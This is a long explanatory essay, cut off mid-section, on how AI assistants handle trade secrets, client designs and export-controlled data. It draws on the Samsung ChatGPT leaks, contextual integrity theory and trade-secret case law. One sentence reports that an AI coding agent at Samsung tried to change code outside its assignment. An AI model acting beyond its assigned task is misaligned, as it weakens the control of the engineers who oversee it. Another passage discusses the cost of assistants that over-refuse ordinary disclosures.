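# How AI Assistants Should Treat Confidential Industrial Information

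## What industrial secrets are and how they reach an AI assistant

Confidential industrial information is technical or commercial knowledge that a firm, its client or a government keeps from the public, such as source code, part drawings, furnace settings and test results. AI assistants are programs like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer questions and carry out tasks described in ordinary language. Engineers, lawyers and managers now use them on confidential material, which goes to another company unless the firm runs the model on its own machines. How an assistant should treat this material depends largely on who owns it and the terms under which the user holds it.

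The most often cited case comes from Samsung Electronics. Samsung had barred staff from using ChatGPT to protect company data, then lifted the ban on March 11, 2023, according to The Register. Employees in its semiconductor division soon told Economist Korea that company data had leaked three times in under 20 days. Fox Business retold the details in English in *Samsung employees reportedly leaked sensitive info on ChatGPT by accident*. One employee hit an error while running source code for measuring equipment and asked ChatGPT for a fix. Another uploaded a program that tracks defective equipment and yield (the share of chips that come out usable) and asked for a faster version. A third recorded a meeting on a phone, transcribed it with a speech recognition app, and gave ChatGPT the text to produce minutes, according to *Can't take it back*, a blog post by the software vendor AdGuard.

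Of the three incidents, Samsung has acknowledged the source code leak, while the accounts of the yield program and the meeting come from what employees told one outlet. A Samsung official told Economist Korea only that the matter was internal and difficult to confirm. About a month later, Samsung told staff in a memo that Bloomberg saw that engineers had accidentally leaked internal source code by uploading it to ChatGPT. The Japan Times (2023), which carried Bloomberg's story, added that it was unclear what the information included.

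None of these reports describes the material reaching another user, though later retellings tend to assume it did. Economist Korea wrote that the code had been "entered as learning data for American companies", in the machine translation that Dissent (2023) posted in *Concerns turned into reality*, but that looks like an inference. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, said at the time that it could train on what users submitted, as Gordon (2023) noted in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*, but this is not evidence that it trained on these submissions. The public evidence supports little more than the cautious wording in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 768*, that ChatGPT "allegedly retained" the data. Sharma's *The hidden cost of Ctrl+V*, a legal column from August 2026, treats the episode as an example of secrets resurfacing in other people's answers, which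 the reports don't support.

Samsung first responded by capping each question at 1,024 bytes, about a thousand characters, and opening an investigation of the staff involved. Around the start of May 2023 it banned generative AI tools in one of its largest divisions. The notice went to the division that makes phones and appliances (Kim, 2023, *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*), even though the reported leaks had come from the chip division. Samsung said it worried that the data would be stored on outside servers and be hard to retrieve or delete, and that other users might see it. It threatened to dismiss violators, then said the ban was temporary and steered staff towards an in-house system named Gauss.

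The ban did not last. *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (Nam, 2026) reported that Samsung's phone and appliance division began allowing the three assistants in June 2026, while continuing to use Gauss. Ten days after that report, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced that the arrangement had been extended to every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea, for work that includes research and manufacturing. The worry about design, process and customer data remains, but *We Need ChatGPT and Gemini* (Song, 2026) reports analysts' view that Korea's chipmakers concluded they could not risk falling behind.

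Many workers besides Samsung's engineers have shared sensitive company information with AI tools. In the National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Oh Behave! The 2026 Cybersecurity Attitudes And Behaviors Report* (2026), a survey of 5,000 adults in five countries, 32% of people who use AI at work said they had done so without their employer knowing. The Alliance is a nonprofit, though it produced the survey with CybSafe, a security company. The figure is also self-reported, and people differ on what counts as sensitive. Perhaps more telling, 43% said their employer had not clearly explained what they may share.

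In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), uploads of sensitive company information or copyrighted material to public AI tools were most common among employees who said their organization had banned generative AI, at 67%, compared with 33% where there was no policy. The researchers suggest that outright bans may be ineffective. But the causation could easily run the other way, since a recent leak gives a firm a reason to impose a ban, as happened at Samsung.

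### Three kinds of material

A stamp reading "confidential" can mean quite different things, and the difference that matters most is who has the power to lift the restriction.

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable measures, such as contracts and access limits, to keep secret. If the reports are right, Samsung's yield program would be a typical candidate. The owner can publish a trade secret, license it or hand it to an AI provider, but can also lose it by accident. Sharma explains that in Indian law, protection ends once the information reaches someone who owes no duty of confidence.

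A client-confidential design is a drawing, model or specification that a client has shared under a contract or professional duty limiting its use. The firm that receives it has the file on its own server, and its staff work with it every day, so it can come to feel like the firm's own property. Only the client can release it. A manager who tells staff to go ahead and upload the design is giving a permission that the manager does not have. This happens a good deal, to judge by the previous year's edition of the survey, in which the National Cybersecurity Alliance (2025) asked what people had shared behind their employer's back. Client data made up 44% of the answers, close behind internal company documents at 50%. (People could evidently name more than one.)

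Export-controlled technical data is technical information that may not be released to certain foreign persons or places without government authorization. Only the state can lift the restriction, so the consent of the owner or client is not enough. Showing the data to a foreign colleague in the same office can be a breach, because the law treats some releases inside the country as exports, known as "deemed exports". South Korea has a related category, "national core technology", which already affects how companies adopt AI. The memory chip maker SK Hynix has been considering ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and would start with work unrelated to national core technology, according to Seoul Shinmun's *삼성 이어 SK하이닉스도 챗GPT 도입 검토* (2026).

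The rights holder of a piece of confidential information is the firm or person entitled to decide who may have or use it. The rights holder of a trade secret is its owner, and the rights holder of a client's design is the client. Export-controlled data also has a rights holder, but the rights holder's permission alone does not determine who may have or use it.

### The turbine blade

A single document can fall under all three headings. For example, an engineer might work at a small supplier that makes turbine blades for an engine manufacturer. The manufacturer sent the blade drawing under a nondisclosure agreement, which lets the supplier use it to make this part and show it only to staff who need it. The supplier strengthens the blades with its own heat-treatment schedule, a sequence of temperatures and holding times that it developed over many years and has never shown to anyone outside,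 including the customer. The blade also has a military variant whose technical data are under export control.

Some blades have lately been coming out of the furnace slightly bent, and the engineer wants an AI assistant to help find out why. The assistant probably needs both the shape and the schedule to give a useful answer. The supplier's managers can approve sharing the schedule but not the drawing, which belongs to the customer, and neither they nor the customer can waive the controls on the military data. The engineer might work from a single process sheet that combines dimensions from the drawing, furnace settings and a note on how the military variant differs. Sharing that sheet would require all three permissions, none of which the engineer can grant.

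An assistant may see little sign that information is confidential. A drawing usually carries a confidentiality notice in its corner, but when somebody copies only the dimensions into a spreadsheet, the assistant receives a column of numbers without the notice.

The supplier also has reason to keep the furnace schedule from its own customer, because the engine manufacturer could use it to take the work to a cheaper shop. So a question about the drawing can properly go to the customer, but the customer is about the worst possible recipient for the furnace settings. An assistant can't tell that difference from a label that says only "confidential".

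### How an assistant handles what it receives

A prompt is everything the model receives to produce one answer. It includes the user's question, any attached files and usually some standing instructions that the user never sees. The context window is the amount of text the model can take in at once. Within one chat, the product normally resends the earlier messages to the model with each new one, so a drawing an engineer attached in the morning is still part of the prompt in the afternoon, even if the new question is about something else.

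Two features add material to the prompt that the user did not put there. File retrieval searches a connected document store and copies passages that seem relevant into the prompt. Memory saves notes from one conversation and adds them to later ones.

Training is a separate process, in which a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers using very large amounts of text. People often confuse it with typing into a chat window, and the "learning data" line in the Samsung coverage may be an example. A drawing in the context window affects the answers in that conversation, but it can affect what other people see only if someone later adds it to a training set. Whether the provider may do that depends mostly on settings and contract terms.

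An agent is an assistant that acts through tools, for instance by searching files, running code or sending email. Samsung's chip designers now use one called Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic. Jacobs reports in *Samsung says Claude Code can cut chip design work* that it has cut some tasks from weeks to days, but has also tried to change code outside its assignment, so engineers still review its output. Jacobs describes unwanted edits rather than leaks, but an agent that goes beyond its task when editing might also do so when reading files or sending email.

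The provider is the company that runs the model and receives what users type or upload. The deployer is the business that builds a product on the model or configures it for its staff or customers. In Samsung's 2026 arrangement, OpenAI is the provider and Samsung is the deployer, with controls over which employees can use what. In 2023, Samsung had only lifted its ban on the chatbot its engineers were using.

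### Ways in

The simplest way a secret reaches an assistant is as text that a user types or pastes. Samsung's 1,024-byte cap was meant to limit this, and it would stop most people from pasting a whole program. But some of the most valuable industrial secrets are short. The cap would do very little to protect the blade supplier, whose entire heat-treatment schedule might be a dozen temperatures and times.

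Uploads contain more than the user has in mind. An engineer who attaches a process sheet to ask about one row also sends every other row and the note on the military variant. Meeting transcripts are worse because they record unedited conversation. A production meeting at the supplier might cover the customer's drawing, furnace trouble and a colleague's sick leave, and the person who asks for minutes uploads all of it. Software can now join meetings and transcribe them automatically, so the phone and speech recognition app used in the Samsung case are no longer necessary.

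Retrieved files enter the prompt without anyone choosing them individually. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) describes workers giving AI tools direct access to email, cloud storage and customer databases. Okta sells access-control software and has an interest in the subject, but the practice is hardly in dispute. Once the supplier's engineer has connected the shared drive, a question about bent blades could pull in another customer's drawing because it contains similar words. If the assistant has memory, a note saved during work for one engine manufacturer may also turn up in the prompt months later, while the engineer is preparing a quotation for its competitor.

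### Ways out

An engineer's material reaches the provider before the assistant replies. Sharma regards that transfer as decisive, writing that "the harm is complete the moment the enter key is pressed". This seems too strong as a general rule, since a provider that has promised confidentiality by contract differs from one that has promised nothing. The material can then travel further by several routes, most of which the engineer cannot see.

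- The answer itself goes to whoever asked. This is harmless when the engineer supplied the material in the first place. It is less so when an assistant with access to the whole shared drive answers a colleague who was never supposed to see the drawing, or a foreign colleague who may not lawfully see the military data.
- A message to a third party. The engineer asks an agent to write to the customer explaining the late delivery, and the agent, trying to be thorough, includes the furnace settings.
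- A tool call is a request that the model sends to other software, such as a web search. If the agent searches for the cause of the bending and puts the alloy, the temperature and the holding time in the query, the search company now has them. Users rarely think of a search as a disclosure.
- Stored logs. Providers commonly keep copies of prompts and answers for some period, and deployers may keep their own. Anyone with access to the logs, including an intruder, can read the schedule there.
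- Training, if the provider's terms allow it, since models can sometimes reproduce passages from the text that developers trained them on.
- A court order. A judge can require a provider to preserve stored conversations or hand them over, possibly in a lawsuit in which neither the supplier nor its customer has any part.

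## Contextual integrity applied to industrial secrets

The supplier may show the blade drawing to the machinist who cuts the part but not to a rival engine maker, so the word "confidential" doesn't settle which transfers are acceptable. Under contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, each information flow (one transfer of information from a sender to a recipient) is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting the information comes from.

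Helen Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places. Older views of privacy struggled with this, including two that Shmatikov quotes in his lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*. Ruth Gavison defined privacy as a limit on other people's access to a person, which is close to secrecy, and someone walking down a busy street has little secrecy left to protect. Charles Fried defined it as control over information about ourselves, and the walker arguably gave up that control by going out.

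Nissenbaum's alternative is a right to "appropriate flow of personal information". The social research textbook *Bit by Bit* quotes this phrase from her 2010 book *Privacy in Context* in section 6.6.3, "Privacy". Many people would not mind their doctor sending their records to another doctor, but would mind the doctor selling them to a marketing company.

Nissenbaum (2019) argues in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that an information flow that fits its setting takes nothing away from privacy, so it requires no trade-off with efficiency or safety. Likewise, the supplier gives up no confidentiality when its machinist reads the drawing. People who equate privacy with secrecy tend to see a trade-off because work can't get done unless information is shared.

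### The five parameters

Nissenbaum describes every flow by five parameters:

- The subject is the person the information is about.
- The sender passes it on.
- The recipient gets it.
- The information type is what kind of information it is, such as a diagnosis or a salary.
- The transmission principle is the condition under which the sender passes it on, such as "in confidence", "with the subject's consent" or "because the law requires it".

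When a patient tells a doctor about a rash, the patient is both sender and subject, the doctor is the recipient, the information is medical, and the transmission principle is confidentiality. People are classified by their role, so a doctor who learns of the rash as the patient's employer is a different recipient.

A description that leaves out a parameter can hide what has changed. Nissenbaum argues that street cameras change the transmission principle because the watching is no longer reciprocal. People can't look back at whoever is watching the camera feed, as they could at a passer-by. Defenders of the cameras leave out this change when they point out that any passer-by could see the same people.

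The norms belong to contexts, which are spheres of social life such as healthcare, education or work, each with its own roles, activities and purposes. Norms may be written or unwritten, strict or loose, widely known or known only locally. Nissenbaum calls norms already in force "entrenched".

### Judging a new practice

*Privacy in Context* contains a nine-step procedure for judging a new practice, which Internet2, a university networking consortium, reproduces in its extracts from the book. The analyst describes the practice as a set of information flows, identifies the context, the people involved and the transmission principles, and compares the result with the entrenched norms. A practice that departs from those norms is a prima facie violation, which a good argument may still excuse. The analyst then weighs the harms and the effects on freedom, fairness and power, considers how the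 practice serves the purposes of the context, and recommends for or against the practice.

The step about purposes is the most distinctive. Patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which damages their own health and sometimes other people's. So medical confidentiality serves healthcare as well as the individual patient. The same reasoning can also justify limits on a patient's confidentiality. Doctors must report certain infectious diseases to public health officials, and Nissenbaum accepts this because it also serves the purposes of healthcare.

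Suppose the supplier's engineer wants to upload the blade drawing to an outside AI provider to check whether the shop can hold the tolerances (the permitted deviations from each dimension). The context is contract manufacturing, and the purpose fits because the engineer is still trying to make the part. But the nondisclosure agreement limits the drawing to staff who need it, and the provider is not staff, so the upload is a prima facie violation.

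The evaluation could go either way. The supplier would get much of the benefit, but most of the damage from a leak would fall on the customer. An engine manufacturer that can't trust its suppliers with drawings will share fewer of them or make the parts itself. But better checking also produces better blades, which the customer wants. The sensible recommendation is probably to ask the customer, which requires only an email.

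### The theory in symbols

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, with Nissenbaum among them, turned part of the theory into formal logic, so that software can check transfers against a set of norms. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws*, restate the central rule. A permitting norm, φ⁺, gives a condition under which a transfer may happen. A restricting norm, φ⁻, gives a condition without which it may not. Every transfer must satisfy at least one permitting norm and all of the restricting norms:

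send(p₁, p₂, m) → (φ₁⁺ ∨ φ₂⁺ ∨ …) ∧ (φ₁⁻ ∧ φ₂⁻ ∧ …)

Here p₁ sends message m to p₂. The arrow means "only if", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and".

The blade supplier's duty to keep the drawing from outsiders is a restricting norm, which one could write like this:

φ⁻ = [staff(p₁) ∧ outsider(p₂) ∧ holder(m) = customer ∧ type(m) = drawing] → once agreed(customer, p₂)

The part in square brackets uses four of the parameters to specify the transfers that the norm covers, which are those where a member of the supplier's staff sends an outsider a drawing that belongs to the customer. The part after the arrow is the transmission principle. "Once" means "at some earlier time", so the customer must already have agreed to this recipient. If anything in the brackets is false, the norm is satisfied automatically, so it doesn't restrict unrelated emails. A permitting norm joins the same two parts with "and"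 instead of an arrow, so it permits a transfer only when everything in it is true.

Under contextual integrity, a transfer of information that breaks no restriction is still a violation if no norm permits it. This rule suits a hospital, where statutes list the permitted disclosures. A workshop has far fewer written permissions, so an assistant that treated every unlisted disclosure as forbidden would block a great deal of ordinary work.

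The 2006 logic also ignored purposes, which are important in nondisclosure agreements. DeYoung and colleagues added them because American health privacy law permits disclosures for purposes such as treatment. They arranged purposes in a hierarchy, so that giving a blood test counts as a kind of treatment. Similarly, checking a tolerance counts as making the part, but training a general-purpose model does not. They also added clock time for rules such as "within 30 days". This would be needed to represent an agreement that requires the supplier to return drawings by a deadline.

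Another addition covers onward transfers. Under American financial privacy law, an outside company that receives customer data from a bank generally may not share it with another outside company unless the bank could lawfully have done so directly. A similar rule would suit AI services. The provider could pass the supplier's files to a cloud host only if the supplier could have sent them there itself.

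Some duties are hard to handle this way. DeYoung and colleagues left out sections of both laws that don't regulate specific transmissions, including one that requires agencies to set "appropriate standards" for security. A clause requiring "reasonable care" of a drawing would pose the same problem.

### Six transfers at the blade supplier

For industrial information, the parameters stay the same except that the rights holder replaces the subject. The verdicts below assume that the nondisclosure agreement has no clause about AI services and that nobody has asked the customer yet.

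| Transfer | Rights holder | Sender | Recipient | Information type | Transmission principle | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance check, in-house | Engine manufacturer | Engineer on the job | Assistant on the supplier's own machines, open only to the blade team | Blade drawing | In confidence, to make this part, only to staff who need it | Appropriate. Nobody new gets the drawing, and the purpose fits. |
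| Tolerance check, outside | Engine manufacturer | Engineer on the job | AI provider | Blade drawing | The same | Prima facie violation. The purpose fits, but the provider is not staff. The customer could agree to it. |
| Colleague's question | Engine manufacturer | Assistant searching the shared drive | Engineer on another customer's account | Blade drawing | The same | Inappropriate. The colleague is staff but doesn't need the drawing. |
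| Quotation for a competitor | Engine manufacturer | Agent drafting the quotation | Rival engine manufacturer | Dimensions from the drawing | The same | Inappropriate. Both the recipient and the purpose are wrong. |
| Model training | Engine manufacturer | Provider, from stored chats | Provider's training set, and possibly later users | Blade drawing | The same | Inappropriate, even if the supplier accepted terms that allow training. The permission was not the supplier's to give. |
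| Email about a late delivery | Supplier | Agent writing the email | Engine manufacturer | Heat-treatment schedule | Stays inside the supplier | Inappropriate unless the supplier's managers approve. The customer could take the schedule to a cheaper shop. |

The two tolerance checks differ only in the recipient, but that changes whether sharing the information is appropriate. A filter that searches for the word "confidential" would treat them alike.

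Model training fits the scheme least well, because the provider is both the sender and the recipient, and only the use changes. Anupam Datta, one of the logicians who developed the 2006 version, has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth parameter. In 2019 Nissenbaum was "increasingly persuaded", mainly because a company can get around restrictions on data transfers by buying the firm that holds the data. AI services seem to be at least as good a reason to add use.

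The email about the late delivery could also do damage even if it leaves out the schedule. If the agent explains in enough detail why the blades bent, a metallurgist at the engine manufacturer might work out the furnace settings. Nissenbaum discusses this kind of inference as movement up a "data chain", where the crucial question is whether the norms for the original data are sufficient for what somebody can infer from them. For trade secrets they often are not, since a rule against sending the schedule does little good if the explanation reveals it.

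### From persons to firms

Nissenbaum wrote about personal information, whereas industrial secrets such as a furnace schedule are not about a person. Few scholars, if any, seem to have argued directly for extending the theory to firms' secrets. The theory's limited scope makes it easier to borrow. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, calls it a benchmark rather than a full theory of privacy, and Nissenbaum (2007) offers it as a model for evaluating flows rather than a full definition. As a practical step toward this extension, Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, list a paper that applies the theory to data leakage detection, which companies use to stop files from leaving.

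*The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), a critique by the law professor Diamantis, comes closest to rejecting the theory. Scholars who favor the theory have compared Google's search engine to a public library, which keeps its readers' borrowing records confidential. But Diamantis had to show a driver's license to get a library card. If Google is like a library, it might argue that people who search without identifying themselves violate Google's privacy. Diamantis treats this as a result that anyone who favors privacy would want to avoid.

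Graves and Katyal (2021) argue in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* that trade secrecy law is increasingly used for "open-ended concealment", which withholds information the public should have. Describing a firm's secrets in the language of privacy could make this worse by giving them some of the moral weight of personal privacy.

There is good reason to keep the justifications for privacy and industrial secrecy separate. Privacy protects people from shame, discrimination and loss of autonomy, while a supplier whose heat-treatment schedule leaks could lose a competitive advantage. Still, the argument from purposes applies fairly well to industrial secrets. Firms invest in know-how and share drawings with suppliers partly because they expect others to respect the limits, just as patients talk to doctors because they expect confidentiality.

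Replacing the subject with a rights holder also moves the theory closer to the control view that Nissenbaum rejects. She treats the subject's consent as one transmission principle among many. In a client relationship, the client's consent settles most questions because the contract gives the client that power. The other parameters still help an assistant determine whose consent it needs and for which recipient.

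A bigger practical problem is that outsiders can't see the norms. Almost everyone knows roughly what a doctor may repeat, and a language model can pick it up from ordinary text. Only the supplier and the engine manufacturer know what their nondisclosure agreement permits, and the engineer asking the question may never have read it. Contextual integrity allows for local norms like these, but an assistant can't apply a clause that nobody has shown it. Firms also rely on unwritten norms. *Knowledge protection in firms* (2018), a study of HP Labs, found that trustworthy employees and internalized codes of behavior were important in promoting open communication. An assistant has no access to such codes unless somebody writes them down.

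Export controls fit contextual integrity worst, because the theory describes people by their roles in a setting, such as engineer or customer, while these controls can depend on a colleague's nationality, which has nothing to do with the job. One can still write "only with government authorization" as a transmission principle, or as one more restricting norm in the logic, but Nissenbaum's procedure allows a breach if the argument for it is good enough. An engineer who finds that sharing the military data would serve everyone's purposes still needs the authorization, so it seems better to treat export rules as a fixed limit that applies before any weighing.

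### Objections to the theory

Critics have long complained that the theory favors existing norms. Nissenbaum accepts that it starts with a presumption in their favor, which she justifies by arguing that they often represent a settled compromise between many interests. She concedes that critical theorists may call this naive, since some practices survive because they suit the powerful. But she replies that the presumption is only a starting point, and that the evaluation can be used to expose bad norms as well as defend good ones.

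Diamantis thinks this underestimates gradual change. A company that shifts its data practices in small steps may never noticeably violate people's expectations, and each new practice becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. Courts would make the process hard to reverse, because a company that loses can adjust the practice and try again, while a ruling against privacy changes what people expect.

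Shifting norms are less of a threat to client-confidential designs than to personal data. A contract puts the limits in writing, and they do not normally loosen because engineers have got used to ignoring them. In a National Cybersecurity Alliance survey, many workers said they had shared sensitive company information with AI tools without their employer knowing. That is evidence of a habit, but it does not give anyone permission to upload a customer's drawing. Trade secrets are more vulnerable to shifting norms than client designs are, because they also depend on unwritten custom inside the firm.

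Contexts also overlap. The engineer's chat with an outside assistant is part of a manufacturing contract, an employment relationship, a software subscription and perhaps a defense program. Diamantis argues that each side will describe the context to suit itself, and that the theory offers no way to choose between the descriptions. The theory also does not rank the values that the evaluation has to weigh, such as freedom, security and efficiency. Nissenbaum handles conflicts between contexts case by case. Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, acknowledge that more work is needed on how contexts form and get their purposes.

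In the logical version, every restricting norm must hold, so the engineer has to satisfy the customer's contract, the employer's policy and the export rules together, whichever context is the "real" one. This is predictable, though it will sometimes block a transfer that everyone involved would have accepted. For an assistant that can't check with the customer, predictability is probably worth those blocked transfers when a mistake would be hard to undo.

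The objection most relevant to AI is that no settled norm yet covers a user telling an AI something. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Interactive Glossary* calls such a gap a lacuna and treats it as a reason for further evaluation, whereas a strict reading of the 2006 logic would forbid the transfer. In 2019 Nissenbaum also dropped the requirement to find an older practice for comparison, because so many new practices have no good precedent. The analyst can map the information flow and then evaluate interests, values and purposes directly.

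Comparisons are still useful if they are specific to the service. An assistant on the supplier's own machines is much like the design software the engineer already uses. A provider that has promised confidentiality is more like an outside inspection laboratory, which the supplier would presumably clear with its customer before sending a drawing. A chatbot whose terms allow training resembles a consultant who reserves the right to reuse the notes, and few firms would show that consultant a client's design. Because these services differ, a single norm may never fit every case in which a user tells an AI something.

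### How research on language models uses the theory

AI researchers have taken up contextual integrity with enthusiasm, and some have built benchmarks on it, such as *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, which scores wrongful withholding as well as wrongful sharing. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue that much of this work applies the theory inadequately. They checked nine works on language models against four tenets, which they took from Nissenbaum:

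- Privacy is appropriate flow. Eight of the nine works measured something else, such as leaks of "sensitive" data or breaches of regulations.
- Appropriate flows follow the norms of a context. None of the nine passed. They used substitutes for norms, such as statutes, survey answers or general instructions to share as little as possible.
- A flow has five parameters. Seven works used all five.
- The evaluation procedure tests whether the norms themselves are legitimate. None of the nine even mentioned it.

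The neglect of evaluation dates back to at least 2017. *Contextual Integrity through the Lens of Computer Science*, a survey from that year by Benthall, Gürses and Nissenbaum that Diamantis cites, found that none of the computer science papers it covered had based its technical work on that part of the theory.

For industrial secrets, the most important complaint is that researchers substitute laws and survey results for norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Surveys record what people prefer, which can also differ from the norm. Many patients, for example, might prefer that doctors never report a disease. The paper also finds that none of the nine works checked whether a model's answers changed when researchers reworded the question or reordered the answer options, although models are known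 to be sensitive to both. This casts some doubt on the scores, whether or not one accepts the theory.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu do not dismiss the nine works. They accept that parts of the framework are useful for checking compliance, as long as nobody claims more than that. By their standard, judging a disclosure by the terms of a nondisclosure agreement is a compliance check, even if it uses the five parameters. This is probably enough for most industrial secrets, since the supplier and its customer mainly want the agreement kept.

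A compliance check is not enough when the agreement works against the purposes of the setting. Suppose the tolerance check finds a corner on the blade so sharp that the part is likely to crack in flight, and the engine manufacturer ignores the supplier's warnings. If the agreement makes no exception for safety, the supplier would fail a compliance check by sending the drawing to the aviation regulator. Sending it would also be a prima facie violation under Nissenbaum's procedure, but the procedure then requires weighing the passengers' lives and the purpose of making engines that work. As with doctors reporting an infectious disease, the result would very likely favor telling the regulator.

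## What happens to a trade secret or a client's design once it is given to an AI service

When the blade supplier's engineer uploads the process sheet, the AI provider receives both the supplier's furnace schedule and the dimensions from the customer's drawing, and the legal consequences differ. The schedule may no longer be a trade secret. The supplier may also have broken a contract by sharing the customer's dimensions, even if nobody at the provider opens the file.

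### The legal test

In the United States, the owner of a trade secret can sue in federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) defines a trade secret as almost any technical or business information, including designs, formulas and manufacturing processes, that meets two conditions.

One requirement is that the information be valuable because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The definition used to refer to what "the public" knew, but Congress changed it in 2016, so the test now depends on what other blade makers know. A furnace temperature that every heat treater knows is not a trade secret, even if nobody else knows it. The schedule should meet this requirement, since the supplier's rivals and customer do not know it and could profit from it.

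The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, but the Act does not list those measures. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for criminal cases, sets out secrecy and reasonable measures as separate steps. A company can fail the first by guarding something its rivals already know, or the second by leaving valuable information unprotected.

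To win a lawsuit, the owner must then show that somebody misappropriated the secret and that this caused or threatened damage. Misappropriation includes acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means such as theft, bribery or a broken promise of secrecy. It also includes using or disclosing a secret without consent after learning it under a duty to keep it secret. Reverse engineering and independent derivation are lawful, so a rival may buy a blade, cut it open and work out the heat treatment from the grain of the metal.

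The knowledge requirement is a serious obstacle to suing an AI company. In June 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by the AI developer xAI because it had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees (Law360, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). A firm whose engineer pasted a furnace schedule into a chatbot would probably have an even harder time, since there may be no one at the provider who knows the schedule is there.

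Under the Act, a person who learns a secret by accident or mistake can still misappropriate it by using or disclosing it after finding out that it is a secret and was received that way, unless that person's position has materially changed in the meantime. So a supplier that discovers an accidental upload has good reason to write to the provider the same day. It is much less clear whether training a model on the file would count as a change of position.

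Like the American Act, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires secrecy, commercial value because of secrecy, and reasonable steps by whoever lawfully controls the information. Secrecy is judged against what is known in the circles that normally deal with such information. A secret can also lie in the "precise configuration and assembly" of its parts, which would help a supplier whose individual temperatures appear in textbooks but whose sequence does not. Independent discovery is lawful in Europe too, according to *The Trade Secrets Directive* (2024) from LESI, an international society of licensing professionals. The Directive works through the national laws of the member states, and Dubey's *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (2026) examines how far it has harmonized them.

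### Disclosure to someone with no duty of confidence

The owner of a trade secret, unlike a patent holder, cannot publish the information and still stop others from using it, so it matters a great deal who receives the secret and what they have promised.

The leading U.S. authority is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Company* (1984). Monsanto had given health, safety and environmental data to the Environmental Protection Agency to get its pesticides registered. A federal statute let the agency publish some of such data and use it to evaluate other companies' products. Monsanto argued that this took its property without compensation. The Court accepted that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. It also said that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no obligation to protect its confidentiality loses the property right, a rule that now worries users of AI.

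The rule applies even when the recipient has told nobody, because a recipient with no duty of confidentiality is free to publish, sell or use the secret. The owner has no legal way to prevent this, so the information stays secret only as long as the recipient keeps quiet.

The outcome for Monsanto depended on when it had submitted the data. The statute promised confidentiality between 1972 and 1978, so Monsanto could reasonably expect the agency to keep data submitted in those years confidential. It had no such expectation for data submitted after Congress changed the rules in 1978, because it knew what the agency could do with them. The situation of AI users is fairly close, since they also hand over information under terms that someone else wrote and that change from time to time. The relevant terms are those in force on the day of the upload.

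Under the 2016 Act, a duty of confidence can arise from the circumstances, without a signed agreement. One probably would if the supplier sent a blade to an inspection laboratory it had used for years. It's harder to find an implied duty when a chatbot's written terms let its provider reuse what people type.

### Trinidad v. OpenAI

*Trinidad* is the first decision to deal directly with what happens to a trade secret shared with a generative AI service, according to IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection*. Rebecca Trinidad sued OpenAI in July 2025 without a lawyer. She said that she had developed methods for "cultivating emergent identity and sovereign agency" in AI systems while using ChatGPT, and that OpenAI and its partners had turned them into products. She said these products included ChatGPT's memory across conversations, its agent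 feature, and a companion device she called "Soul Shard".

On January 5, 2026, Judge Jon Tigar of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed all of the plaintiff's claims in *Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc*. On trade secrets, he reasoned that Trinidad had not alleged any measures to keep her "protocols and frameworks" secret, and that by her own account she had developed them in ChatGPT, which meant giving them to OpenAI. He then quoted the rule from the Monsanto case.

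Trinidad replied that OpenAI's terms make users the owners of the output, but Tigar answered that owning information does not make it secret. Trinidad also argued that her consent should not count because the terms were a coercive contract she had no chance to negotiate. Tigar held that this didn't matter either, because she had agreed to the disclosure by accepting the terms. Whether a court would enforce that agreement as a contract, he said, was a separate issue from whether she had protected her secrets.

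The dismissal was "with prejudice", so she cannot file the same claims again. Tigar called it "highly improbable" that she had greatly improved ChatGPT by chatting with it and that OpenAI had watched and copied her. Courts had also repeatedly dismissed her similar suits against other AI companies as frivolous. These reasons had little to do with trade-secret doctrine.

The result seems right for someone who takes no precautions and uses a consumer account, but it's hard to draw broader conclusions from it. Trinidad had no lawyer to argue that OpenAI owed her a duty of confidence, and Tigar largely assumed that it did not. The order doesn't quote the terms or discuss whether she could have opted out of training. She had also cited her own online publications to prove that she owned the work, which would weaken any claim that it was secret. The blade supplier, by contrast, could point to confidentiality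 agreements and restricted access. A trial court's ruling also does not bind other judges, even in the same district.

IPWatchdog concludes from this case and one other that sharing secrets with a public AI platform without safeguards is "legally equivalent to disclosing it to the world". A few paragraphs about a claim that was never likely to succeed are weak support for such a broad conclusion. Still, any company accused of stealing a secret that had passed through a consumer chatbot would cite *Trinidad*, and the secret's owner would need to explain why its case is different.

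### United States v. Heppner and the privilege rulings

The other case is about legal privilege. When a client talks confidentially with a lawyer to get legal advice, attorney-client privilege lets the client withhold the conversation from the other side, including the government. A related rule, the work product doctrine, protects material prepared for a lawsuit.

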